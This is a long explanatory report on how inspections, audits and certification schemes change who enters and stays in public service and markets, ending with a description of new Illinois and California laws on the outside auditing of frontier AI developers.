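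The lower rate of re-election could also mean that parties, by dropping careless deputies, are selecting for skill at hiding wealth rather than for honesty. The study would detect a corrupt deputy who parks an undeclared Bentley outside parliament, but it would count one who keeps the money offshore as clean. Its data therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A third fewer applicants in China

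China's current campaign against corruption began at the end of 2012, when Xi Jinping took power. *Anti-Corruption and Selection into State Jobs* (Hong, 2026) reports that the authorities had investigated 394 officials of provincial rank or higher by the end of 2020, compared with 151 in the twenty years to 2012. Inspectors visited central departments and cities at different times, so researchers can compare those already inspected with those not yet inspected.

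Lai and Li (2024), in *China's Anticorruption Campaign and Civil Servant Fever*, studied applications for jobs in central government departments between 2012 and 2017. These jobs are among the most prestigious in the Chinese state. After an inspection, a department had about one-third fewer applicants than uninspected departments. The missing applicants stopped applying for government jobs rather than switching to other departments.

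The jobs had become less attractive because officials who took bribes were more likely to get into trouble, and because there was much less spending on banquets, tourism and trips. Legal pay had not changed.

How a one-third fall in applications affects the quality of recruits depends on who stopped applying. Hong reports that applicants for national civil service jobs in the 2010s had on average a 1 in 68 chance of getting one. Suppose 6,800 people compete for 100 posts, which go to the highest scorers in an exam. If a third of the applicants drop out at random, the new top 100 will come from roughly the top 150 of the original field, so the quality of recruits will barely change. But if the best 100 all take jobs at banks instead, the department will have an entirely different set of recruits, even though applications have fallen by less than 2 per cent.

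Lai and Li simulated the quality of recruits rather than measuring it directly. Their simulations suggested that incoming officials might be less able than before but more *prosocial*, meaning more concerned with the good of others. They regard both changes as potentially useful, because many government tasks need integrity more than brilliance and able people may produce more in private companies.

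### Able recruits and honest applicants

Jiang, Shao and Zhang (2020), in *The Price of Probity*, are less optimistic about the loss of ability. In 2018 and 2019 they surveyed government officials who were studying part-time for a master's degree in public administration, a common step towards promotion, and asked them what they had done at college. The sample was 791 officials, from one or two programmes in each of six regions, according to *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants*, a summary by the research centre Stanford SCCEI.

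The researchers then compared these answers with the number of senior officials under investigation in the province and year in which each person was recruited. For each additional official under investigation, recruits reported 22 per cent fewer college activities and 19 to 25 per cent fewer achievements, such as scholarships or running a student organisation. They were also 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to come from a poor or rural family.

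Jiang and colleagues argue that corruption had served as unofficial pay. When the anti-corruption campaign reduced it, able graduates could find better jobs elsewhere, and those from poor families could not afford to accept a low salary. More of the state's recruits then came from well-off families, and these recruits were less supportive of a property tax on people with several homes.

The survey reached only officials who had stayed in government and enrolled in a degree, and heavy enforcement may have affected who did either. College achievements are an odd measure of ability, because someone who ran three student societies may be talented or may be good at making useful contacts. If the campaign put off the second kind of person, the loss of talent is smaller than it looks.

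Hong, by contrast, found no significant difference in cognitive ability between applicants whose college city had already been inspected and those whose city had not. The applicants, nearly all new graduates, had applied to 90 state organisations in two provinces between 2011 and 2017, and he compared their test scores within each organisation and year. Those from inspected cities scored higher on integrity and on motivation for public service.

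| Study | People studied | Ability after more scrutiny | Honesty or concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Li | Applicants to central departments | Lower, in simulations | Higher, in simulations |
| Jiang and colleagues | Officials already recruited | Lower | Not studied |
| Hong | Applicants to state enterprises and public institutions | No significant change | Higher |

An integrity score from a job application may be unreliable, since a dishonest applicant will try to look honest. Applicants have 10 to 15 minutes to answer between 100 and 240 questions, and the test compares their answers with each other to find inconsistencies. The company that runs it keeps the exact method secret. A graduate who had just watched inspectors arrest people in his city might also have been more careful with his answers.

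Two other results make this explanation less likely. Hong obtained the 2019 evaluations of 1,205 employees at five of the organisations, and those who had applied after an inspection of their college city had better ratings. He also found, using surveys of 7,823 students, that inspections had not changed students' integrity scores but had made those with high integrity keener on state jobs. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from different people applying, rather than from the same people becoming more honest.

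The findings on ability may differ partly because the researchers studied different jobs. Hong's sample excludes civil servants who enter through the government's own exams, the group covered by the other two studies. The researchers also used different measures of ability, including reasoning test scores and the number of college activities.

Hong's comparison would also miss a general loss of able applicants, so his finding on ability does not rule one out. All his applicants in a given year were considering the same organisations. If an organisation stopped paying for banquets and everybody knew it, able graduates from inspected and uninspected cities would have lost interest equally, and the comparison would show no difference. It measures what people learned from seeing an inspection nearby, and much less of how the whole campaign changed the value of the job.

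### Losing perks or disliking scrutiny

The Chinese evidence does not always fit the claim that scrutiny drives good people away, because the able graduates may have left for better pay. Suppose a government job pays a salary of 100 and brings in another 30 in bribes and favours. A graduate with a private offer of 120 takes the government job if he is willing to accept the extra 30. Once inspectors stop the bribes and favours, he takes the private job because it pays 20 more.

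An equally able graduate who would never take a bribe values the job at 100 both before and after the inspection. With an outside offer of 120, she never applies. With an offer of 95, she applies both times, and she may like the job better once her colleagues are honest. In this example, the people who leave are both able and corruptible, so the state loses ability and gains honesty at the same time, as it does in Lai and Li's simulations.

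Officials' perks were not all bribes. An honest official might have enjoyed an official banquet or trip without feeling corrupt, and would have lost those too. Losing either kind of perk is a pay cut, which a government can reverse by raising salaries while keeping the inspectors. Losing honest people because they find inspection insulting or frightening would be much harder to fix. Neither Jiang and colleagues' figures nor Lai and Li's separate the effect of lost perks from that of aversion to inspection, but Hong's more honest students became keener on state jobs, which suggests that inspection did not insult most of them.

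### Plagiarists in public service

A candidate pool can improve and still be worse than average. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Liu, Peng and Wang, 2026) used plagiarism-detection software on more than half a million graduate dissertations from China and matched the names to lists of people who had entered public service. Universities commonly refuse a degree if more than 15 per cent of a dissertation is copied. Among public officials, 19 per cent were over this limit, compared with 14 per cent of people in the private sector.

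Within the public sector, officials over the limit were also promoted at a rate 10 to 15 per cent higher than colleagues with similar experience and education. So their superiors' decisions did not offset whatever draws dishonest people into the service, and may have reinforced it.

The civil servants in this sample passed their entrance exam between 2014 and 2022, after the campaign against corruption had started. This result and Hong's finding that inspections attracted more honest applicants could both be correct, because Hong measured a change, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a level. Both would hold if, say, the share of plagiarists among new officials had fallen from 25 per cent to 19 per cent. There is no comparable figure from before 2014 to test this.

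Universities adopted plagiarism-detection software at different times, and plagiarism fell when they did, partly because more dissertations came in just under the limit. But students who had copied more than their classmates were still more likely to enter public service. The software could lead a student to reduce his copying from 20 per cent to 14 and get his degree, without making him any more honest.

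The researchers found that judges who had studied under the stricter rules later made slightly fewer rulings that favoured well-connected parties. Some students may have learned better habits from the checks, which would be a lasting form of discipline rather than selection.

### Measuring dishonesty with dice

Plagiarism is a useful measure because it happened before the career began, when checking was poor. Most research on honesty and career choice has instead used a game in which participants roll a die in private and report the result. The researchers pay more for some numbers than for others, and participants can lie without risk because nobody else sees the die.

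Liu and colleagues gave this game to 387 people who had applied for a job at a Chinese legal research institute. Each person rolled a die ten times and was paid according to how many sixes they reported. Honest reports would average 1.67 sixes per person. If 100 people report a total of 250 sixes instead of about 167, some of them have lied, though we can't tell which.

The game is therefore much better for judging groups than individuals. Liu and colleagues classed anyone who reported more than two sixes as a "high reporter", but more than a fifth of honest people would get that many by luck. Only someone who reports six or more looks really suspicious, since an honest person would do so about once in 400 attempts. Luck adds noise to any comparison, so the true link between dishonesty and other behaviour is probably stronger than the measured one.

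Researchers in several countries have used tasks like this to test whether dishonest people want government jobs. Hong lists two studies from India, by Banerjee, Baul and Rosenblat (2015) and by Hanna and Wang (2017), in which dishonest people were more drawn to state jobs. Later studies found the same in Ukraine and Argentina. But in Denmark, which has little corruption, Barfort and co-authors (2019) found that honest students were more interested in working for the state. None of these studies found a strong link between ability and wanting a state job.

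The obvious explanation is that dishonest people go where there is something to steal, though Denmark and India also differ in many other ways, such as pay, job security and the prestige of government work, which might matter differently to honest and dishonest people. None of the studies varied the amount of corruption to see whether people's choices would change.

In a laboratory experiment, Brassiolo and co-authors (2021) varied the opportunities for corruption in the jobs that college students could choose. The dishonest students moved towards jobs where they could take more. This is the clearest evidence that opportunity itself affects who applies, and it supports the idea that monitoring can improve the candidate pool before anyone takes office.

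### From a die to a career

A career takes decades, but a student who chooses a job in a laboratory experiment gives up only an hour and a little money, and does not have to get past a recruiter. Most applicants to China's civil service fail, so recruiters' choices matter more than students' preferences, and a dishonest student may want the job but never get it. Hong found that state organisations gave a lot of weight to ability and that applicants with more integrity also had a somewhat better chance of being hired.

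But behaviour in the game does seem to reflect something lasting. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people who reported more sixes had copied more of their dissertations, often years earlier and with a degree at stake. The link was modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.26 to 0.30, where 1 would mean roughly that the two measures rose and fell together. People's stated attitudes to dishonesty were much less informative. Only their answers about paying someone else to write a dissertation were clearly associated with plagiarism.

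Plagiarism was related to conduct in office. Chinese courts assign similar cases to judges more or less at random, so Liu and colleagues could compare how different judges handled them. Judges who had plagiarised ruled more often for well-connected parties, and more litigants appealed against their decisions. They were also more likely to face a corruption investigation later. New judges whose senior mentors had plagiarised gradually began to rule like their mentors, so a few dishonest entrants can affect the conduct of others.

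These two links are separate, and neither is strong enough to predict an individual's career from a few dice rolls. Together they make it reasonable to treat the laboratory results as evidence about groups, particularly about which way a change in monitoring would shift them.

The dice game also does not distinguish corruptible people from those who would steal under any circumstances, because it only identifies people who cheat when they cannot be caught. Two groups of applicants with identical scores could therefore respond to an audit in completely different ways.

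When courts streamed trials live, the differences between plagiarists and other judges became much smaller. Many of the dishonest judges were evidently able to restrain themselves while people were watching. For such officials, how they behave in trials without a camera matters at least as much as how they got the job.

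## Firms under inspection and certification

Firms can often choose who examines them, unlike most judges and town councillors. A company can usually decide whether to apply for a safety or privacy certificate, and in many regulated markets it also picks and pays its own auditor.

Firms also leave in different ways from elected officials. Customers may desert a bad firm, a regulator may shut it, or its owners may drop one line of business and keep the rest. Someone replaces a mayor who loses office, but a firm that closes may have no successor, and its customers go to the firms that remain. Selection among firms therefore depends on which firms grow as well as on which enter and leave.

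A firm's character is also less fixed than a person's, since new owners can change it quickly. Most of the research therefore measures what firms do, such as how much they pollute, rather than classing them as honest or corruptible.

### A badge for chemical companies

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. An accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

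*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the programme asked for a lot of activity but set no targets. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices. One code required continuous work on reducing waste, which a company could have satisfied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

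King and Lenox used American factories' yearly reports of their toxic chemical releases. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Their data cover about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

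Members tended to be large, well known and in the dirtier branches of the industry. They also polluted more than similar firms, though the difference was modest. By King and Lenox's estimates, a firm with a 9 per cent chance of being a member in 1990 would have had a 12 per cent chance if its emissions relative to similar plants had been one standard deviation higher, and about a 19 per cent chance if instead its size had been one standard deviation greater.

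The 1990 figures are weak evidence that Responsible Care attracted dirty firms, because the association was much older than the programme. Many members had joined for other reasons and then had to accept it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, since they knew what membership involved. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the estimated effect was only about half as large and barely statistically significant. Firms that left in those years were dirtier than non-members too. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

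Membership did not make firms cleaner either. King and Lenox found in their main estimates that members reduced their emissions more slowly than similar non-members. When they compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, though more confident that it brought no improvement.

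Over the same period, the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to non-members. If so, dirty firms that joined to escape attention succeeded. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, making them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

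King and Lenox concluded that such schemes probably need informed outsiders who can check members and punish them. They pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care later provided a partial test of this idea when it began requiring members to obtain third-party certification in 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

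In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King was more hopeful about the reformed programme. He wrote that effective schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification supplies the checks but not necessarily the pressure, which may be why it changed so little. These results concern members' behaviour, so they do not show whether certification drove any dirty firms out.

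### A seal for websites

TRUSTe, an American certifier, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. Its founders included reputable companies that hoped private certification would spare them federal regulation. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices and on complaints from users. In ten years it withdrew two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

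Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the web's most popular. He took his ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau.

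| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman reported the same result in the journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011). One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered free gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Another belonged to a company whose advertising software reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver.

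TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. Its seal was also a promise about privacy, and a site could follow every rule while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that ordinary users take the seal as a general sign of good business practice. His results are therefore better evidence about what the seal was worth to users than about whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

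Part of the gap reflects the kind of site that sought certification. A site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimates imply that about 7 per cent of those certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. That gap is smaller but still statistically significant.

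BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it examined them in more detail. Edelman treats its better figures as a sign that stricter checks work. That is plausible, but the figures rest on only three bad sites. The difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate had the opposite sign. The careful checking also slowed the scheme, which issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants.

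Edelman also looked up TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had an untrustworthy rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. He used each site's current rating for every year, so the rise must come from changes in membership, not from old members behaving worse. The comparison is therefore one of the few direct measures of selection among firms. It may overstate the rise somewhat, because bad sites that closed before the tests were not counted as untrustworthy.

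### Who gains most from a weak check

A seal that is easy to get attracts the firms that gain most from looking respectable. Suppose a seal costs 5 and any firm that pays gets it. A famous shop gains only 2 from displaying it, because customers already trust the shop. An honest but unknown shop gains 8. A site that collects email addresses to sell gains 15, because few people would register without some reassurance. Only the unknown shop and the site that sells addresses apply.

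If the certifier catches seven in ten of the sites that sell addresses, the seal is worth only 4.5 on average to such a site. That is less than the fee, so these sites do not apply. The honest unknown shop still does, so the seal starts to indicate honesty. Tetenov's approval tests filter applicants in the same way.

The certifier has little reason to be strict. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that it may earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. He also suggests that some users are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal and others never do, so sites still have a reason to pay for one. The good reputation of the first certified sites can then keep attracting customers to much worse sites for years.

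Dirty chemical companies had a similar reason to value membership. They were more likely than clean ones to face lawsuits and protests, and membership helped them argue that they had followed accepted practice. An honest firm also has a reason to join if an accident at a rival's plant would damage its own reputation. King and Lenox found both kinds of member, so the average pollution of members does not describe all of them.

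### Inspecting the accountants

A firm cannot ignore compulsory inspection, but it may be able to leave the market that the inspectors cover. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended more than fifty years of self-regulation by the American auditing profession. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which began inspecting the accounting firms that audit public companies in 2003. A firm that disliked being inspected could give up its public clients and keep its private ones.

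DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that the more than 600 small auditors who stopped auditing public companies were worse than those who stayed. The auditors who left were more likely to have avoided reviews by other accountants or broken the PCAOB's rules, and those who did face a review or inspection got worse reports. Their former clients' new auditors were stricter and more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

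Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), in *Further evidence on the effect of regulation*, used different measures of quality and did not find that the small auditors who left were worse than the small firms that took over from them. They looked at how often clients later had to correct their published accounts, and at *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and not on cash received.

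The two results could both be right. DeFond and Lennox mostly measured how an auditor dealt with the people checking it, while Fargher and colleagues examined the accounts it had approved. An auditor that had already decided to leave would have had little reason to follow the PCAOB's new rules, so it may have broken them because it was leaving. This would not explain bad reports from earlier reviews, but an auditor with disorderly files may still get the numbers right.

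Some auditors may also have left because of cost. Preparing for an inspection probably costs an auditor with two public clients much more per client than one with fifty, so some small auditors would have left however good they were. If most of the auditors who left did so for this reason, they should differ little in quality from those who stayed, as Fargher and colleagues found.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites research that found little evidence that bad inspection reports led American companies to change auditor. According to the article, auditors also increase their own risk of dismissal when they report weaknesses in a client's controls. Voters have a reason to remove an official they learn has stolen, but a company's managers may prefer an auditor with a poor inspection report to one who is likely to criticise them.

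Inspections may still improve the work of auditors who stay. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize accounting firms that the PCAOB inspected every year with those it inspected every three years. Clients of the firms inspected every year had better audits and paid higher fees. The number of public clients a firm has determines how often the PCAOB inspects it, so part of the difference could be due to firm size.

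### Suppliers in Brazil's audited towns

Brazil's lottery audits of town governments also affected the firms that did business with those governments. Colonnelli and Prem (2022), in *Corruption and Firms*, found that the number of firms in audited towns rose after the audits, with the increase concentrated in industries that depend heavily on public contracts and relationships with the government. Firms with political connections suffered. The audits also had effects outside the towns they covered, so the benefits came partly from deterrence and not only from what the auditors uncovered.

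Because of the lottery, this is good evidence that an audit can change who operates in a market. One likely reason, which Cox and Ribeiro (2023) raise, is that a less corrupt town chooses its suppliers for efficiency rather than connections. Builders without connections then have a reason to start bidding. But the new firms are not necessarily honest. Some may have stayed away earlier only because another firm had already bribed the mayor.

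In *Revealing Corruption*, Colonnelli, Lagaras and colleagues (2022) followed firms that audits had exposed in illegal dealings with the government. On average, these firms grew afterwards, even though they won fewer public contracts. Their growth varied widely depending on how deeply they were involved in the illegal dealings.

Some of these firms may have been capable businesses that paid bribes because local officials expected it, and that found other customers when the contracts stopped. If so, the audits moved them out of public contracting without putting them out of business. That is a success for a town that wants honest suppliers. Whether it is also good for the firms' new customers depends on whether the firms cheat them too, though private buyers presumably notice cheating sooner than towns do.

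Politically connected firms and firms exposed by the audits are different groups, though they may overlap. A connected firm can lose business after an audit without appearing in the report, if the official who favoured it becomes more careful. So the harm to connected firms does not contradict the growth of exposed ones.

### When the audited firm hires the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. If the legal limit is 100 and a plant emits 160, an auditor who reports 160 may lose the client, while one who reports 95 will probably be rehired the next year. Even if auditors never changed their behaviour, the lenient ones would get more and more of the work, because plants would choose the auditors least likely to report their violations.

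Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment. One group of plants no longer chose their own auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and had a central fund pay them. They also arranged back-checks, in which someone else repeated some of an auditor's measurements to see whether the results agreed. The remaining plants stayed under the usual system.

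Under that system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was typically higher, so the regulator received many false passes. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false pass. Plants in this group also reduced their pollution.

The reduction in pollution is the most important result. More honest reports alone would have given the regulator a better list of offenders without making the air or water cleaner. It seems that plants had been polluting partly because they could rely on a clean report, and that some stopped when they no longer could. This is a discipline effect on the plants, and probably on the auditors as well.

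Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how audits were checked all at once, so their main comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Central payment might do little if auditors expected the plants to choose them again the next year, and random assignment might do little if auditors had no reason to measure carefully. Two years is also a short time to see honest auditors enter the trade or lenient ones leave it, so the experiment provides little evidence about selection among auditors.

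Even when a government assigns the inspectors, those being inspected may still have a way to pay them. In China, outside companies operate cities' air-quality monitoring stations, and a reform assigned these companies to cities in a way unrelated to the cities' earlier economic or environmental record. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that cities then bought from the companies that ran their monitors, and that air pollution dropped around the time they signed the contracts. The reform had no such effect on purchases where the responsible officials were 58 or older and so no longer eligible for promotion.

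It is more likely that cities were buying favourable treatment from their monitoring companies than that they happened to clean their air in the same month as a purchase. The timing suggests this, and only officials with a promotion to gain behaved this way. A ban on direct payment would not prevent such purchases, so the regulator would also have to look at what else the audited party buys from the auditor.

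Freedom to choose an auditor does not always lower standards. In *Do Chinese Firms Respond to U.S. Regulation with Compliance Shopping?*, Donley, Jiang and Reichelt studied Chinese companies whose local auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Between 2007 and 2022, companies switched both to and from local auditors. Over the whole period, moving to a local auditor was generally associated with better reporting, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were switching to avoid inspection.

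Hong Kong is a second exception. In 2010 it began allowing mainland Chinese companies listed on its stock exchange to use mainland auditors instead of requiring Hong Kong ones. Audit fees fell, and auditors gave fewer qualified or critical opinions. *Does Allowing Cross-Listed Firms More Freedom in Auditor Choice Reduce Audit Quality?* (2024) attributes this to Hong Kong auditors having been too cautious before, rather than to a decline in standards. A fall in unfavorable reports is as ambiguous as a fall in recorded corruption unless there is a separate measure of what the firms were doing, as there was in Gujarat.

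### Clean air one day in six

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the polluter knows when it will take place. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors record air quality only every sixth day, while satellites collect data every day. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found significantly worse air on the days without monitoring.

The gap came from short reductions in pollution on monitored days. The reductions were largest when pollution was high and cities were most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and were closely associated with wood products and mining.

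This shows timed behaviour rather than selection, because the same factories and city governments were there on Tuesday, when the monitor was on, and on Wednesday, when it was off. Comparing the two days cannot show whether monitoring helps polluters that time their emissions well to outlast their competitors, but it does show that timing like that of Puerto Rico's mayors can occur within a single week.

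The result still matters to anyone who uses monitoring records to decide which firms or cities to trust, because a city that is clean only on monitored days has the same official record as one that is always clean. Picking the monitored days at random would make it much harder to time pollution around them.

Some local authorities seem to have gone further and switched monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped recording on days when the county itself had forecast bad air. They started with a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. It recorded 33 per cent less often on days with a pollution alert. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

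A factory that postpones its polluting work until an unmonitored day at least makes the air cleaner on monitored days, but an authority that shuts down a monitor only conceals the pollution. Choosing monitoring days at random would not help, because the authority can see how polluted a day is before deciding whether to turn off the monitor. Mu and colleagues consider satellites and other remote sensing a possible remedy, since the local authority does not operate them.

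### What makes bad firms leave

Whether a scheme attracts bad firms or removes them depends mostly on whether a bad firm is likely to fail the check and whether it can stay in business without being checked.

| | Bad firms usually pass | Bad firms usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may decline the check | Bad firms join if the badge is worth more than the fee | Bad firms stay out but remain in business |
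| Firms must take the check or leave the market | Firms leave mainly because of the cost | Bad firms reform or leave |

TRUSTe is the clearest case of a seal that attracted bad firms. Responsible Care looks similar, but the evidence that the programme itself attracted heavy polluters is weaker than King and Lenox's main result suggests. BBBOnLine may have kept bad sites out, but those sites could still trade without its seal, so a strict voluntary scheme helps only customers who notice the seal and care about it.

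Gujarat already required plants to submit to audits, which was evidently not enough. The law made plants want clean reports, and auditors provided them. When Duflo and colleagues made a false pass harder to get, plants polluted less. For a regulator, getting plants to pollute less is at least as good as driving them out of business, as long as the checks continue.

Compulsory checks with a high fixed cost can also remove the wrong firms. If an inspection costs every firm 10, it will drive out a good firm that earns 8 and leave a bad one that earns 50. The 600 small auditors that left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley are the best candidates for bad firms that inspections removed, but Fargher and colleagues' results make it uncertain how many were bad. To find out, researchers would need a pre-law measure of quality that did not depend on whether the auditor cooperated with its reviewers.

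Auditors who gave up public clients could still work for private companies, whose audits the PCAOB's inspectors do not cover. If the worst auditors did leave the public market, investors in public companies gained, but some of the bad work may have moved to private companies, where fewer people would find it.

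## How AI developers are audited before release

Where a law or a promise calls for an outside auditor, AI developers usually choose and pay the auditor themselves, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment there. These arrangements are very new, and the first audits that an American state requires do not start until 2028. Until then, outside auditors in the United States need the developer's agreement.

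### The model or the company

Outside auditors can examine a model or the company that made it. Suppose a developer has a policy of testing each new model for how much it helps people make biological weapons, and holding back any model that scores above 40. In a model audit, outsiders run their own test and may find that the true score is 55. In a company audit, they check whether the developer ran its test, recorded the result honestly and gave someone the authority to stop the release.

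An audit of a model and an audit of the company's procedures can reach opposite results. If the policy had set the limit at 80, the company could release the model that scored 55 and still pass the procedural audit, because it would have followed its own rule. A company that skipped its tests would fail that audit even if its model turned out to be harmless. A model audit also goes out of date sooner, since the developer may change the model a month later, while a company's procedures usually apply to one model after another.

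American state laws mostly deal with companies. The governments that do their own testing mostly look at models.

### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models need an audit only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

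Each of these companies must publish a framework for dealing with *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

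The company defines its own risk thresholds in the framework. Once a year, the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including by following that framework. Two companies with very different thresholds could therefore both pass.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The audit is announced, because the company knows that an auditor will examine every year. It is also annual rather than tied to releases, so a model released in February could be almost a year old before auditors looked at how the company had prepared it. For each release, the company must write its own transparency report, summarising its risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators took part. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, however, that the company may publish this report at the same time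 as it releases the model.

Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read this material on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules do not stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

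However, developers may have little choice of auditor at first. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify, because ordinary auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may not be independent enough.

The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law and the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Latham & Watkins say that the state's copy is redacted too, while Cooley (2026) mentions redaction only for the published version. If Latham & Watkins are right, officials may have to judge a company without seeing the redacted passages.

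A bad report does not itself stop a release or trigger a fine. The state's attorney general would have to sue, and the penalty would be at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. But Cooley warns that the report could also show regulators where a company is weak and become evidence in a lawsuit.

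Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must identify federal requirements at least roughly equivalent to its own, and that companies could then follow those instead. No federal audit requirement exists yet, but DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the auditors that developers hire. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

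### Regulating the auditors in California

California law already required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to have it audited. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which mainly deal with the auditors.

The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law states that no developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary.

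A developer might still want an audit because, if it were later sued over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A recognised auditor may charge the company market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The auditor has to report to the state each year on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, but it does not have to report which companies did badly.

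The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a covered audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and must turn down work if another tie would be likely to impair the auditor's independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

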